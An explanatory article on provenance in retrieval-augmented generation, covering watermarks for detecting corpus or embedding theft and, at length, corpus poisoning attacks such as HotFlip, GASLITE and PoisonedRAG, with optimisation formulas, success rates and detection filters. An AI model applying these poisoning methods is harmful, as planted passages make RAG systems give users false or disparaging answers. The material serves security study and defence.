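# Adversarial retrieval and watermarks for tracking provenance in retrieval-augmented generation

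## What does provenance mean in a retrieval-augmented system?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by searching a collection of documents, called its corpus, for relevant passages and passing them to a language model along with the question. Hospitals, law firms and banks use RAG because the model can draw on records it never saw in training, and because updating the corpus costs far less than retraining the model.

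In a RAG system, provenance is the record or evidence of where an answer, a document, or one of the lists of numbers that the system searches by came from. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, grouped source tracing and watermarking under accountability, but most papers cover only one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, sorted 118 papers on protecting RAG systems by what each one measured. Forty-seven measured whether a system resists manipulation or credits the right source, and 18 measured whether an auditor can detect that a system used a given corpus. They also had some concern about whether the evaluation was independent in 109 of the 118, because the people who design a defence almost always test it themselves.

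### From question to answer

Suppose a customer asks a manufacturer's RAG system how long the warranty on a pump lasts. The operator has already split the company's documents into passages and run each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Real embeddings are long (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 numbers per passage), but two numbers are enough to show the idea. The operator stores each vector next to its text.

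The retriever embeds the customer's question with the same model and compares the result with every stored vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here q is the question's vector, d is a passage's vector, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and double bars denote a vector's length. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In this example, all the vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), three passages might score as follows.

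| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty terms | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Installation guide | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Staff holiday calendar | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages. With k = 2, these are the warranty terms and the installation guide. The system pastes these two passages, and no others, into a prompt, and the language model, or generator, writes the answer from them. The retriever scores passages by comparing vectors and doesn't check whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

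### Which document caused this answer?

An operator asks this when a user reports a wrong answer. The attacker is a contributor, someone who can add documents to the corpus but cannot modify the retriever or the generator. Corpus poisoning means adding documents so that the retriever returns them for chosen questions. In the pump example, a contributor might plant a passage with the vector (0.8, 0.6) that promises a ten-year warranty. The passage scores 1.00 and pushes the installation guide out of the top two, so the prompt contains both the planted passage and the genuine terms.

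Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the passages that caused a reported wrong answer as a set whose removal stops the system from giving that answer. The planted warranty passage meets this definition, unlike the holiday calendar. The whole corpus would probably meet it too, so a useful trace also has to leave out harmless passages. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every text in the corpus and the internals of both the retriever and the generator. Their operator can read the whole corpus but rents the two models from other companies, and so can only send them queries.

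*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a question and answer to a passage, then goes one step further and locates the characters where the offending text starts and ends. This matters when most of the passage is sound.

Sometimes an error comes from the model's training rather than from a retrieved document. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) proposes asking the model the same question without any documents, and attributing the error to the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This check is sensible but not conclusive, since a planted passage could repeat a mistake the model would have made anyway.

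### Is the stored vector the one that belongs there?

The operator also worries that an attacker could change the vectors without changing any text. This takes deeper access than an ordinary contributor has, because the attacker must be able to write to the vector store or to the pipeline that fills it. Replacing the installation guide's vector (1, 0) with (0.8, 0.6) sends the guide to the top of the list for the warranty question, and a reviewer who reads the corpus sees nothing wrong.

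In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) surveyed seven widely used vector stores and found that none checks the integrity of its vectors by default. Wanger studies attackers who smuggle secrets out of a company inside slightly altered vectors, and proposes a digital signature that ties each vector to its source text and to the model that produced it. Any later change to the vector breaks the signature, whatever the attacker's aim. The scheme fails if the attacker steals the signing key or if the vector was already bad when it was signed.

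*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines the bad-vector case on small offline devices. These devices receive signed packs of text with precomputed vectors, because computing the vectors on the device is slow (about 29 minutes for 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi 5). The attacker is the publisher or an insider there, so the signature is valid but proves only who sent the pack. The device could recompute each vector and compare it with the one in the pack, but the same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the check has to allow some tolerance.

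An attacker can alter vectors within that tolerance without failing the check. In the pump example, the warranty terms lie about 16 degrees from the question and the installation guide about 37, so the attacker must turn the guide's vector by more than 21 degrees to put it first. Vectors in real corpora are much closer together, so a smaller turn can be enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set one tolerance from the gap between the 8-bit and 32-bit versions of a small embedding model, and found that for 98 to 100% of queries an attacker could put a wrong passage first without failing the check. On the Raspberry Pi, an attack under that tolerance cut the share of correct answers from 0.75 to 0.39.

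### Is someone else's system using my data?

The owner asking this question is outside the suspected system. The attacker now controls everything the operator could inspect in the earlier cases.

When the data are documents, the attacker is an operator who has built a RAG system around a stolen corpus to avoid the expense of building one. *RAG-WM* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites costs of about $120 million for Cyc and $5.1 million for DBpedia, both large knowledge bases. The attacker controls the whole pipeline. *SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker can paraphrase or translate retrieved passages before they reach the generator, and can delete documents that no query ever retrieves or that look statistically odd. The owner has only black-box access, so they can send questions and read answers but cannot see the system's corpus, retriever or generator.

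In *WARD*, Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) consider a provider who takes published articles without permission. They define the owner's problem as deciding whether a given set of documents is in a RAG system's corpus, with only black-box access to the system. The decision covers the set as a whole, so weak evidence from many documents can add up. The owner may also alter the documents before publishing them, which makes watermarks possible.

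When the data are embeddings, the attacker is a customer of a company that sells embeddings as a service. Clients send text and receive vectors, but cannot see the model. In *Are You Copying My Model?*, Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) describe model extraction, in which a client submits a large collection of text, trains a new model to reproduce the returned vectors, and sells the same service for less. The client controls the texts and the copy but does not know the original model's structure or training data. The provider can later query the copy, also as a black box. *RegionMarker* (2025) adds that such customers often try to remove any watermark before they start selling the service.

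In both cases the owner finds out afterwards, if at all. Liu and colleagues call a usage detector "an alarm rather than a lock".

### How a watermark test works

A watermark is a hidden signal in data that lets someone with a secret key detect the data or its use. For example, Kwok and colleagues have a language model invent 500 facts about things that do not exist, such as a drug named Xylophine-9. They select 50 of these facts by hashing each one with a secret key and taking the 50 top-ranked results. A language model then writes up each selected fact as a document, called a sentinel, in the style of the corpus. To test a suspect system, the owner asks it what Xylophine-9 does, which a system without the corpus should be unable to answer.

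It might still guess right now and then, or a lenient judge might count a vague answer as a match, so the owner needs statistics. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation, that the protected corpus is not in the system and that each match is a fluke with some small probability p₀. If the owner asks n questions and gets m matches, the p-value is the probability of at least m matches under that hypothesis, which is 1 minus the probability of fewer than m:

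$$p=1-\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\,p_0^{\,j}\,(1-p_0)^{n-j}$$

Lv and colleagues ask 30 questions and set p₀ at 1 in 100. Three matches then give a p-value of about 0.003, and they treat three as enough for an accusation. Tests for marks in embeddings use the same reasoning. The provider queries the suspect service with some texts that should trigger the mark and some that should not, and the null hypothesis is that the two sets of vectors behave alike.

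A provenance test can flag a system that does not use the owner's documents, which is a false positive, or miss one that does, which is a false negative. A false negative may occur because the retriever missed the marked document or because the generator left the identifying detail out of its answer. Requiring a smaller p-value reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and the thresholds in published schemes differ widely. Lv and colleagues accept anything under 0.05, Kwok and colleagues require 0.01, Peng and colleagues 0.005, and Jovanović and colleagues roughly 0.00003. An owner who tested a thousand systems that do not use the documents could expect up to 50 false positives at the 0.05 threshold and most likely none at 0.00003.

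All of these calculations depend on p₀, which is easy to get wrong. Lv and colleagues mark a corpus with made-up relationships between real things, and derive their p₀ of 1 in 100 by assuming that an innocent system picks at random among at least a hundred possible relationships. They found no matches on unmarked systems. But when Kwok and colleagues, who propose a competing scheme, rebuilt these marks and asked several unmarked systems 200 questions each, the match rate ranged from 0 to 29% depending on the corpus and the generator. At 29%, an innocent system has a better than 99% chance of producing at least three matches in 30 questions. The formula would still give a p-value of 0.003 or less, which would be meaningless because it assumes a match rate of 1%.

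A good watermark must be detectable when a system uses the marked data, without causing false positives. It should survive attempts to remove it. It should also be hard to forge, or a thief could add a second watermark to a stolen corpus and claim to own it. Finally, it should do little harm to the answers that honest users get.

A mark that is easy to detect can also make a system's answers less accurate. *Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests existing poisoning attacks as ownership marks. One of them, PoisonedRAG, plants passages that give a false answer to a chosen question. On a set of everyday search questions, the suspect system gave the planted answer 89% of the time, so the mark was usually detected but those replies were wrong. The paper proposes a mark that puts the signal in the reasoning before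 the answer, so that the answer itself can stay correct. The best version was detected equally often, and 17% of the replies lacked the right answer.

### Why a mark must be retrieved

An attack could serve as a mark with so little adjustment because both work only if the retriever returns the document. An owner with black-box access learns about a document only through the system's answers, and a document can affect an answer only if it is retrieved. (Marks in embeddings don't have this requirement, because the suspect service returns its vectors directly.) Zhang and colleagues base their tracing method on the observation that an attacker must write passages that resemble the target question in embedding space, since otherwise the passages never reach the generator.

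Owners have found several ways to get their marks retrieved. Lv and colleagues, who call this retrieval "crucial", attach each marked text to whichever existing passage best matches the test question. The retriever returned the mark for at least 90% of their test questions. Jovanović and colleagues hide their mark in the wording of real articles and ask about the content of each article. In their end-to-end test, with an off-the-shelf embedding model and k = 3, the retriever found the right article 93.6% of the time.

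Poisoners and owners want their passages retrieved by different people. The contributor with the ten-year warranty wants every customer who asks about the warranty to get the planted passage, while the owner of the Xylophine-9 sentinel wants only the person holding the list of test questions to retrieve it. In the two-dimensional picture, the poisoner aims for the direction with the most queries, and the sentinel's owner aims for one with no ordinary queries.

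Poisoning and watermarking rely on the same step, so they are exposed to the same countermeasures. Paraphrasing retrieved passages began as a defence against poisoning, and Lv and colleagues list it among the attacks their watermark has to survive. An operator who cleans a corpus to guard against poisoning may weaken an owner's watermark without knowing it was there.

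## How can an attacker make a retriever return a chosen passage?

The planted warranty passage in the pump example had a vector that pointed straight at the customer's question. A real attacker can't choose a vector directly, only write text, and usually doesn't know how customers will word their questions. Corpus poisoning is therefore a search for a few passages whose vectors lie close to those of as many questions as possible, including questions the attacker has never seen.

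Before *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), attacks made small edits to a passage to raise its rank for one question or a handful. Zhong and colleagues gave their attacker a sample of real questions and white-box access to the retriever, meaning a full view of its internal numbers. Such access is realistic when a system runs one of the many retrievers that anyone can download.

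### Aiming for the middle of a group of questions

Let Q be the attacker's sample of questions, E(q) the vector of a question q, and E(a) the vector of a candidate passage a. The attacker looks for the passage with the highest average similarity to the sample:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(a)=\arg\max_{a}\;\bar{q}\cdot E(a),\qquad \bar{q}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)$$

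Here |Q| is the number of questions in the sample, and "arg max" means the passage that maximizes the expression after it. The two versions are equal because the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average question vector. So the attacker has a single target, this average vector or centroid, however many questions they have collected.

Suppose the attacker targeting the pump manufacturer has two sample questions, one about installation damage with the vector (0.96, 0.28) and one about making a claim with the vector (0.28, 0.96). Their average is (0.62, 0.62), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. If the attacker writes a passage with that scaled vector, it compares with the genuine passages as follows.

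| Question | In the attacker's sample? | Planted passage | Warranty terms | Installation guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the warranty cover installation damage? (0.96, 0.28) | Yes | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| How do I make a warranty claim? (0.28, 0.96) | Yes | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| How long does the warranty last? (0.8, 0.6) | No | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| What does the warranty cover? (0.6, 0.8) | No | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

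With k = 2, the retriever returns the planted passage for all four questions. The passage matches the two unseen questions better than the two sampled ones, because the unseen ones happen to lie between the sampled ones. An attacker with a representative sample of questions on a subject can expect most new questions on it to fall in the same region as the sample.

The same passage would have a similarity of only 0.14 to a question about staff holidays with the vector (−0.6, 0.8). A passage aimed halfway between that question and "How long does the warranty last?" would score 0.71 on both, so on the warranty question it would rank below the terms (0.96) and the guide (0.80). Zhong and colleagues therefore sort the sample questions into groups before they write any passages. They use k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre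 to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They then write a separate passage to plant for each group.

Average similarity is a proxy for the attacker's goal of placing a passage in the top k, which also depends on competing passages the attacker may not be able to see. It seems to be a good proxy. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) found in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that the closer a planted passage came to the centroid, the more often retrievers returned it.

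### Finding words that land there

Computing the centroid takes seconds, but finding text that embeds near it is hard. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't shift a token slightly in the right direction the way they could shift a number. They also can't try every passage, because a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10 to the power of 135 passages of 30 tokens (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*).

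Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 for fooling text classifiers. It relies on the fact that each token has its own vector inside the model. For the token at a given position, the attacker computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the passage's similarity to the target would rise if each entry of that token's vector increased. The effect of replacing token t with token v is then roughly

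$$\Delta\approx(e_v-e_t)\cdot g$$

where e with a subscript is a token's vector and g is the gradient. If g is (0.5, −0.2), replacing a token at (0.1, 0.4) with one at (0.7, 0.1) should raise the similarity by about 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.36. A single matrix multiplication produces this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

The estimate assumes that similarity changes linearly, which is true only for small steps, and swapping one token for another is a large step. When Su and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects, the gradient picked the best token only 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. HotFlip therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. It computes the real similarity for each one, keeps the best if it improves the passage, and moves to another random position. Zhong and colleagues ran 5,000 of these steps for each 50-token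 passage, which produced strings of unrelated words.

HotFlip may draw the same position again after finding no improvement there, which wastes computation. Su and colleagues propose approximate greedy gradient descent, which spreads the shortlist of candidate replacements over the whole passage. For a passage of 30 tokens and a shortlist of 150, it tests the five most promising replacements at every position and makes the best swap. If none of them helps, it tests the next five at every position. In their comparison, the best candidate was on the new method's shortlist more than 85% of the time and on HotFlip's less than 13% of the time.

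The better shortlist helped a lot against ANCE, a retriever trained on pairs of questions and correct passages. The share of test questions for which a single planted passage reached the top 20 rose from 66% to 81% on one dataset and from 76% to 94% on another. Against some other retrievers, the two methods performed about equally well. The test setup also inflates these rates, because the planted passage was ranked against a sample of only 10,000 others. When Zhong and colleagues tested ANCE with a single planted passage in the full corpus of 2.7 million, the passage reached the top 20 for 1% of questions.

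### How well the original attack worked

Zhong and colleagues measured the top-20 success rate, the share of test questions for which at least one planted passage is among the first 20 results. The attacker never saw the test questions. Their two main datasets were Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million web passages.

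Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives top-20 success rates (%) on Natural Questions, with the original figure before the reproduced one.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
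| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |

Contriever learned from raw text without labelled questions, and one planted passage reached most users. The other four retrievers had supervised training on questions paired with correct passages (Contriever-ms is Contriever with such training added), and they were harder to attack. But with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, Zhong and colleagues got at least one into the top 20 results for at least half of the test questions on every retriever.

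The reproduction mostly agrees with the original. The main exception is Contriever-ms, which was far easier to attack than Zhong and colleagues had reported. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original figure but got no reply when they wrote to ask. DPR-nq was harder to attack, at 7% instead of the reported 19% with 50 passages.

Li and colleagues also made the attack much faster. The original code calculates a gradient for each question in a batch and adds up the gradients. They targeted the batch's average vector instead, which cut the time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same graphics card. At those speeds, 500 passages would take 125 hours of computing rather than 2,000. The faster version did slightly worse against the two Contriever models and better against most of the others.

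Contriever is vulnerable partly because it scores passages by the plain dot product, without dividing by the lengths of the vectors as cosine similarity does. In the pump example, stretching the installation guide's vector from (1, 0) to (2, 0) would double its dot product with the question about warranty length from 0.80 to 1.60, more than any passage with a vector of length 1 could score. HotFlip exploits this without being explicitly programmed to. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the planted passages' vectors had an average length of 8.51 in Contriever's embedding space, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. Ben-Tov and Sharif likewise found that retrievers using the dot product were generally easier to attack than those using cosine similarity.

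Planted passages carry over well to other corpora but badly to other retrievers. Zhong and colleagues wrote 50 passages against Contriever using Natural Questions, then added them to a collection of financial documents, where they reached the top 20 for 94% of questions. When passages written against one retriever were tested on another, success was below 0.5% between Contriever and Contriever-ms and zero between unrelated models. The passages also had no effect on BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

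### One topic instead of every question

Most attackers don't need to reach every user. Someone spreading a rumour about a company wants to reach people who ask about that company, and their questions sit close together in embedding space. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on the MS MARCO corpus with GASLITE, their own stronger search method, which changes several tokens per step and averages gradients over slightly altered versions of the passage. Earlier attacks fed tokens directly to the retriever, which is unrealistic because attackers submit text, and the system may split that text into different tokens from the ones they chose. GASLITE discards any change that doesn't produce the same tokens after being converted to text and tokenized again.

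An attacker's success depends heavily on how much they know about the questions. When the attacker knew the exact question, one planted passage ranked first every time on all nine retrievers. When they knew the topic and had half of the recorded questions about it, ten passages planted among 8.8 million reached the top ten for more than half of the remaining questions on six of the nine retrievers, averaged over eight topics. When they targeted questions of every kind, 100 planted passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20% of questions on most retrievers.

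A better search method probably wouldn't raise the topic figures much. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated what would happen if the planted vectors were exactly at the centroids, which real text is unlikely to achieve, and GASLITE's passages already came fairly close to that result. The remaining obstacle is the spread of the questions, which the attacker can address by planting more passages.

In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten copies of a mock advertisement to the corpus. The advertisement never appeared in the top ten results for questions about buying a phone. After they appended optimised text to it, the brand appeared for 76% of held-out questions, about as often as the iPhone, whose keywords appear in roughly 115,000 passages of the corpus.

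### Attacking without any questions

Real questions can be hard to get, because companies keep their query logs private. In their reproduction, Li and colleagues tested an attack that needs the corpus but no questions. It clusters the documents and aims each planted passage at the centre of a cluster. On two small collections, planted passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus reached the top 20 for over 80% of questions against both Contriever models. One of these collections has only 8,674 documents, so 0.01% is a single passage. The attack barely affected the DPR models or Dragon+.

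Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, also do without questions, but drop word-by-word substitution. Their attacker starts from a genuine document that already ranks well and produces a different text with almost the same embedding, so that it ranks well for the same queries. This takes two models. A reconstruction model learns to turn the retriever's internal vectors (one per token) back into text, and gets about 99% of tokens right. A small perturbation model then alters those vectors, and the reconstruction model reads the altered vectors out as a new document. Training the perturbation model means minimising

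$$L=L_{\text{distance}}-\min(L_{\text{words}},\lambda)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the old and new vectors, which should stay small. The second term grows as the new document's words become less like the original's, so subtracting it favors different words. The cap λ, which the researchers set at 5, limits this effect so that the attack doesn't keep making the words more different at the expense of keeping the vectors close. The attack can change all the tokens together, which avoids the guesswork of swapping them one at a time.

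Against SimLM, a retriever built on the language model BERT, the method took about two minutes per document on Natural Questions, while the accelerated HotFlip took almost ten. Its text was also much closer to ordinary writing as measured by perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text), which was 231 compared with 8,022 for HotFlip. The researchers call the two attacks comparable in effectiveness, which slightly overstates the new method's performance. HotFlip put its document in the top ten more often on all six datasets (77% against 49% on Natural Questions), although the new method did better in the top 50 on four of them.

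The planted text makes little sense to a reader despite its low perplexity. The attacker in this work wants to fill search results with useless documents, so the researchers count an attack as successful when the planted document has nothing to do with the query. They describe the output as nonsensical, and three retrieval experts who checked a sample of 30 documents judged that 90% did not answer the question. The lower perplexity mainly helps the documents get past automatic filters, which the next section covers.

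### Do retrievers built on large language models resist?

Most of the retrievers above are built on BERT-style models with roughly 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Newer ones adapt language models with billions of parameters. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested six of the newer retrievers and two older designs in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. They are from the same Amsterdam group that did the reproduction, and they did not develop any of the retrievers they tested.

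In the white-box test, the attacker clustered the training questions and ran HotFlip directly against each retriever to write one 50-token document per cluster. The researchers planted 10 or 50 documents in corpora of millions and repeated each run with five random seeds. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The top-20 success rates with 50 documents, in percent, were as follows:

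| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 110 million | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
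| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Attacks never succeeded against GTE, hardly ever against ReasonIR, and only occasionally against Qwen3. Using a large language model doesn't guarantee this resistance, as Linq's result on HotpotQA shows. Training a retriever for questions that need reasoning doesn't guarantee it either. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed all had such training, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed were easier to attack than Qwen3.

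Larger retrievers seem harder to poison. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The spread of the embeddings may matter as well. On MS MARCO, retrievers whose embeddings point in a narrow range of directions were easier to poison (a correlation of 0.91, though across only seven models). Ben-Tov and Sharif saw the same pattern, and suggested that an attacker needs more passages to cover a wider space. But nobody has shown that spreading the embeddings out would stop poisoning. When Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to spread out its embeddings, it became no better at handling reworded queries, and they report no poisoning test of that model. They also couldn't explain GTE's perfect score, since its developers haven't published its training details.

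The scores also depend on the attack. HotFlip is a fairly weak search method, so a zero could mean that no short text embeds near GTE's question centroids or that HotFlip failed to find one. There is some reason to suspect HotFlip, because Ben-Tov and Sharif found the smallest Qwen3 retriever about as vulnerable to a single-topic GASLITE attack as the average BERT-style model. They haven't reported a test on GTE's 7-billion-parameter model or the larger Qwen3 retrievers, so the table is best read as showing resistance to HotFlip only.

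In the transfer test, the attacker had no access to the target retriever. Li and colleagues planted the documents written against each retriever in the corpora of the others. Every success rate was below 1%, even against Contriever-ms. This is reassuring for an operator whose retriever is secret, but the test covers only the simplest kind of attack. An attacker could also train a copy of the hidden retriever and run a white-box attack on the copy. Li and colleagues did not test this because good copies of such large models are expensive to train.

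An attacker who can send text to the embedding model may not need a copy of it. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of text search, includes a poisoning attack that uses only a model's public interface. The paper reports a trial on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose internals are secret, and on E5, whose internals are public. The attacker used 61 questions to write ten passages, added them to the MS MARCO corpus, and tested them on 62 other questions. Success rates were between 72 and 76% on the two models. The trial was small and covered a limited set of questions, but it suggests that secrecy is a poor defence for any company that rents a commercial embedding model, because the attacker can rent the same one.

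Real systems usually split documents into chunks before embedding them, and many also run the best candidates through a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each chunk together. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that most earlier attacks ignore both steps. Chunking may separate the words an attacker chose to promote a message from the message itself, or the reranker may score the chunk as irrelevant. The paper also proposes an attack that accounts for both steps, so they can't be counted on as a lasting defence.

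### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

A planted passage that reaches the prompt may still not affect the answer if it is a string of unrelated words, because the generator has no message to repeat. Adding a message helps, but makes the passage harder to get retrieved. Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed conspiracy slogan and optimised only the words after it. With ten such passages, the attack reached the top 20 on Contriever for 60% of questions, compared with 98% when every word could be changed.

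To attack a whole RAG system, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that the retriever return the planted text for a chosen question and that the generator give the attacker's chosen answer when it reads that text. The text has a separate part for each requirement. For the generator, a language model drafts a short false account that supports the wrong answer. The attacker checks that a model reading the account gives that answer and redrafts it if necessary, which took fewer than three attempts on average. For the retriever, the attacker puts the question in front of the account, since few texts are closer to the question than its own wording. This version requires no access to the retriever, the generator or the existing corpus.

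Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from Natural Questions and planted five texts for each in a corpus of 2,681,468 texts. The retriever, Contriever, passed the top five texts to PaLM 2, a Google language model. The system answered 70% of the questions correctly without an attack, but gave the attacker's answer to 97% of them once the texts were planted. The attack's success rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, and it was similar across the seven other language models they tried, including GPT-4.

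They also tested each part of the attack alone, and the optimised word strings of Zhong and colleagues, on Natural Questions. They planted five texts per question in every case.

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved texts that were planted | Share of answers the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Optimised word strings | 99% | 1% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
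| The question and the false account | 96% | 97% |

The word strings filled almost all of the search results but changed almost no answers. The false accounts alone filled only about half of the results and still changed more than two-thirds of the answers. Persuasive content therefore matters more than perfect retrieval for an attacker who wants to change answers, at least when the attacker knows the question. White-box access to the retriever added very little, raising the planted share of results from 96% to 100% and leaving the success rate at 97%.

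The 97% figure comes from a setting that favors the attacker. With five planted texts and k = 5, the generator usually received no genuine passage that could contradict the planted ones. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question. All eight generators date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may behave differently. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removes the first advantage by allowing only one planted text per question, and reports that its two attacks outperform existing ones.

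Ben-Tov and Sharif tested an attacker who knew only the topic. They loaded the seven Harry Potter novels into OpenWebUI, a chat application, and inserted ten passages that disparage the main character. They had written these passages for a different corpus, and OpenWebUI used its own method to split the text into chunks. For 65% of 20 questions about Harry, a planted passage was among the three that reached the generator, and 35% of the answers turned negative. When they inserted the same disparaging message without the optimised words, it was retrieved for 5% of the questions and changed none of the answers.

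## Can an operator catch a planted passage or trace an answer back to it?

An operator can try to keep planted passages out of the corpus, drop them from the search results, or trace them after a user reports a wrong answer. If an attacker changes the stored vectors but not the text, the operator needs another kind of check, such as a digital signature.

The admission filters in the papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed check how oddly a passage reads, how far its vector is from normal ones, how many queries it is close to, or how much it resembles other passages. Planted passages have these traits because the traits help them get retrieved or believed. An attacker who knows which trait the operator checks can often avoid it, though doing so weakens the attack somewhat.

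### Odd wording and odd positions

The simplest signal is high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. It should catch HotFlip's strings of unrelated words, but PoisonedRAG's false accounts read like ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of 1,000 random texts from the corpus and used the results to set two thresholds, which they tested against PoisonedRAG. One threshold was above the perplexity of every text in the sample, and the other was above that of 90% of them.

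On Natural Questions, both thresholds missed every planted passage. On HotpotQA, the lower threshold caught 54% of the passages from the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever, but also flagged 18% of the harmless search results. Against the white-box version, in which the attacker optimises each passage's opening words, it caught every planted passage but flagged 80% of the harmless results.

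Another filter measures how far a passage's vector lies from the bulk of the corpus. Plain distance is a poor guide because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here x is the passage's vector, μ is the average vector of the corpus, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. Suppose normal vectors have a standard deviation of 0.3 in one direction and 0.05 in another. A distance of 0.15 from the average is half a standard deviation in the first direction, which is ordinary, but three standard deviations in the second, which is suspicious. The planted passages that exploited Contriever's dot product had vectors about five times the normal length, so this test would probably flag them. It might miss a passage whose vector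 has a normal length and sits in the middle of a well-covered subject.

A passage written to match many questions turns up in many result lists, a property known as hubness. To look for such passages, the operator can run a sample of queries and count how often each passage reaches the top k. In the pump example, the passage aimed at the centroid appeared for all four warranty questions, the genuine warranty terms for three, and the installation guide for one. The genuine terms appeared almost as often as the planted passage because a document that answers common questions is also a hub. A PoisonedRAG passage targets a single question, so it need not be a hub, and the count may miss it.

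Position-based filters also do badly against an attacker who can see their scores. Wanger trained a one-class SVM, which learns the boundary of the region where normal vectors lie, and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random altered vector as more anomalous than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Wanger added random noise of a fixed size, the AUC was 1.00. When an attacker with the same noise budget used the detector's scores to choose the changes, the AUC fell to 0.00, meaning the altered vectors looked more normal than the clean ones. This attacker could set the numbers in a vector directly, which someone who can only submit text cannot do.

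### Passages that are too alike

Attackers often plant several passages for the same question, so that together they fill the search results. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, use this repetition to find them. Their filter embeds every document in the corpus and links each one to its ten nearest neighbours. It then takes a random half of the links, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and removes every link whose similarity does not exceed

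$$\tau=\mu+2.5\,\sigma$$

If the mean were 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.08, only links above 0.90 would remain. The filter flags every document in a clique, a group of at least three documents all linked to one another. Five near-identical passages about a ten-year warranty would probably form a clique.

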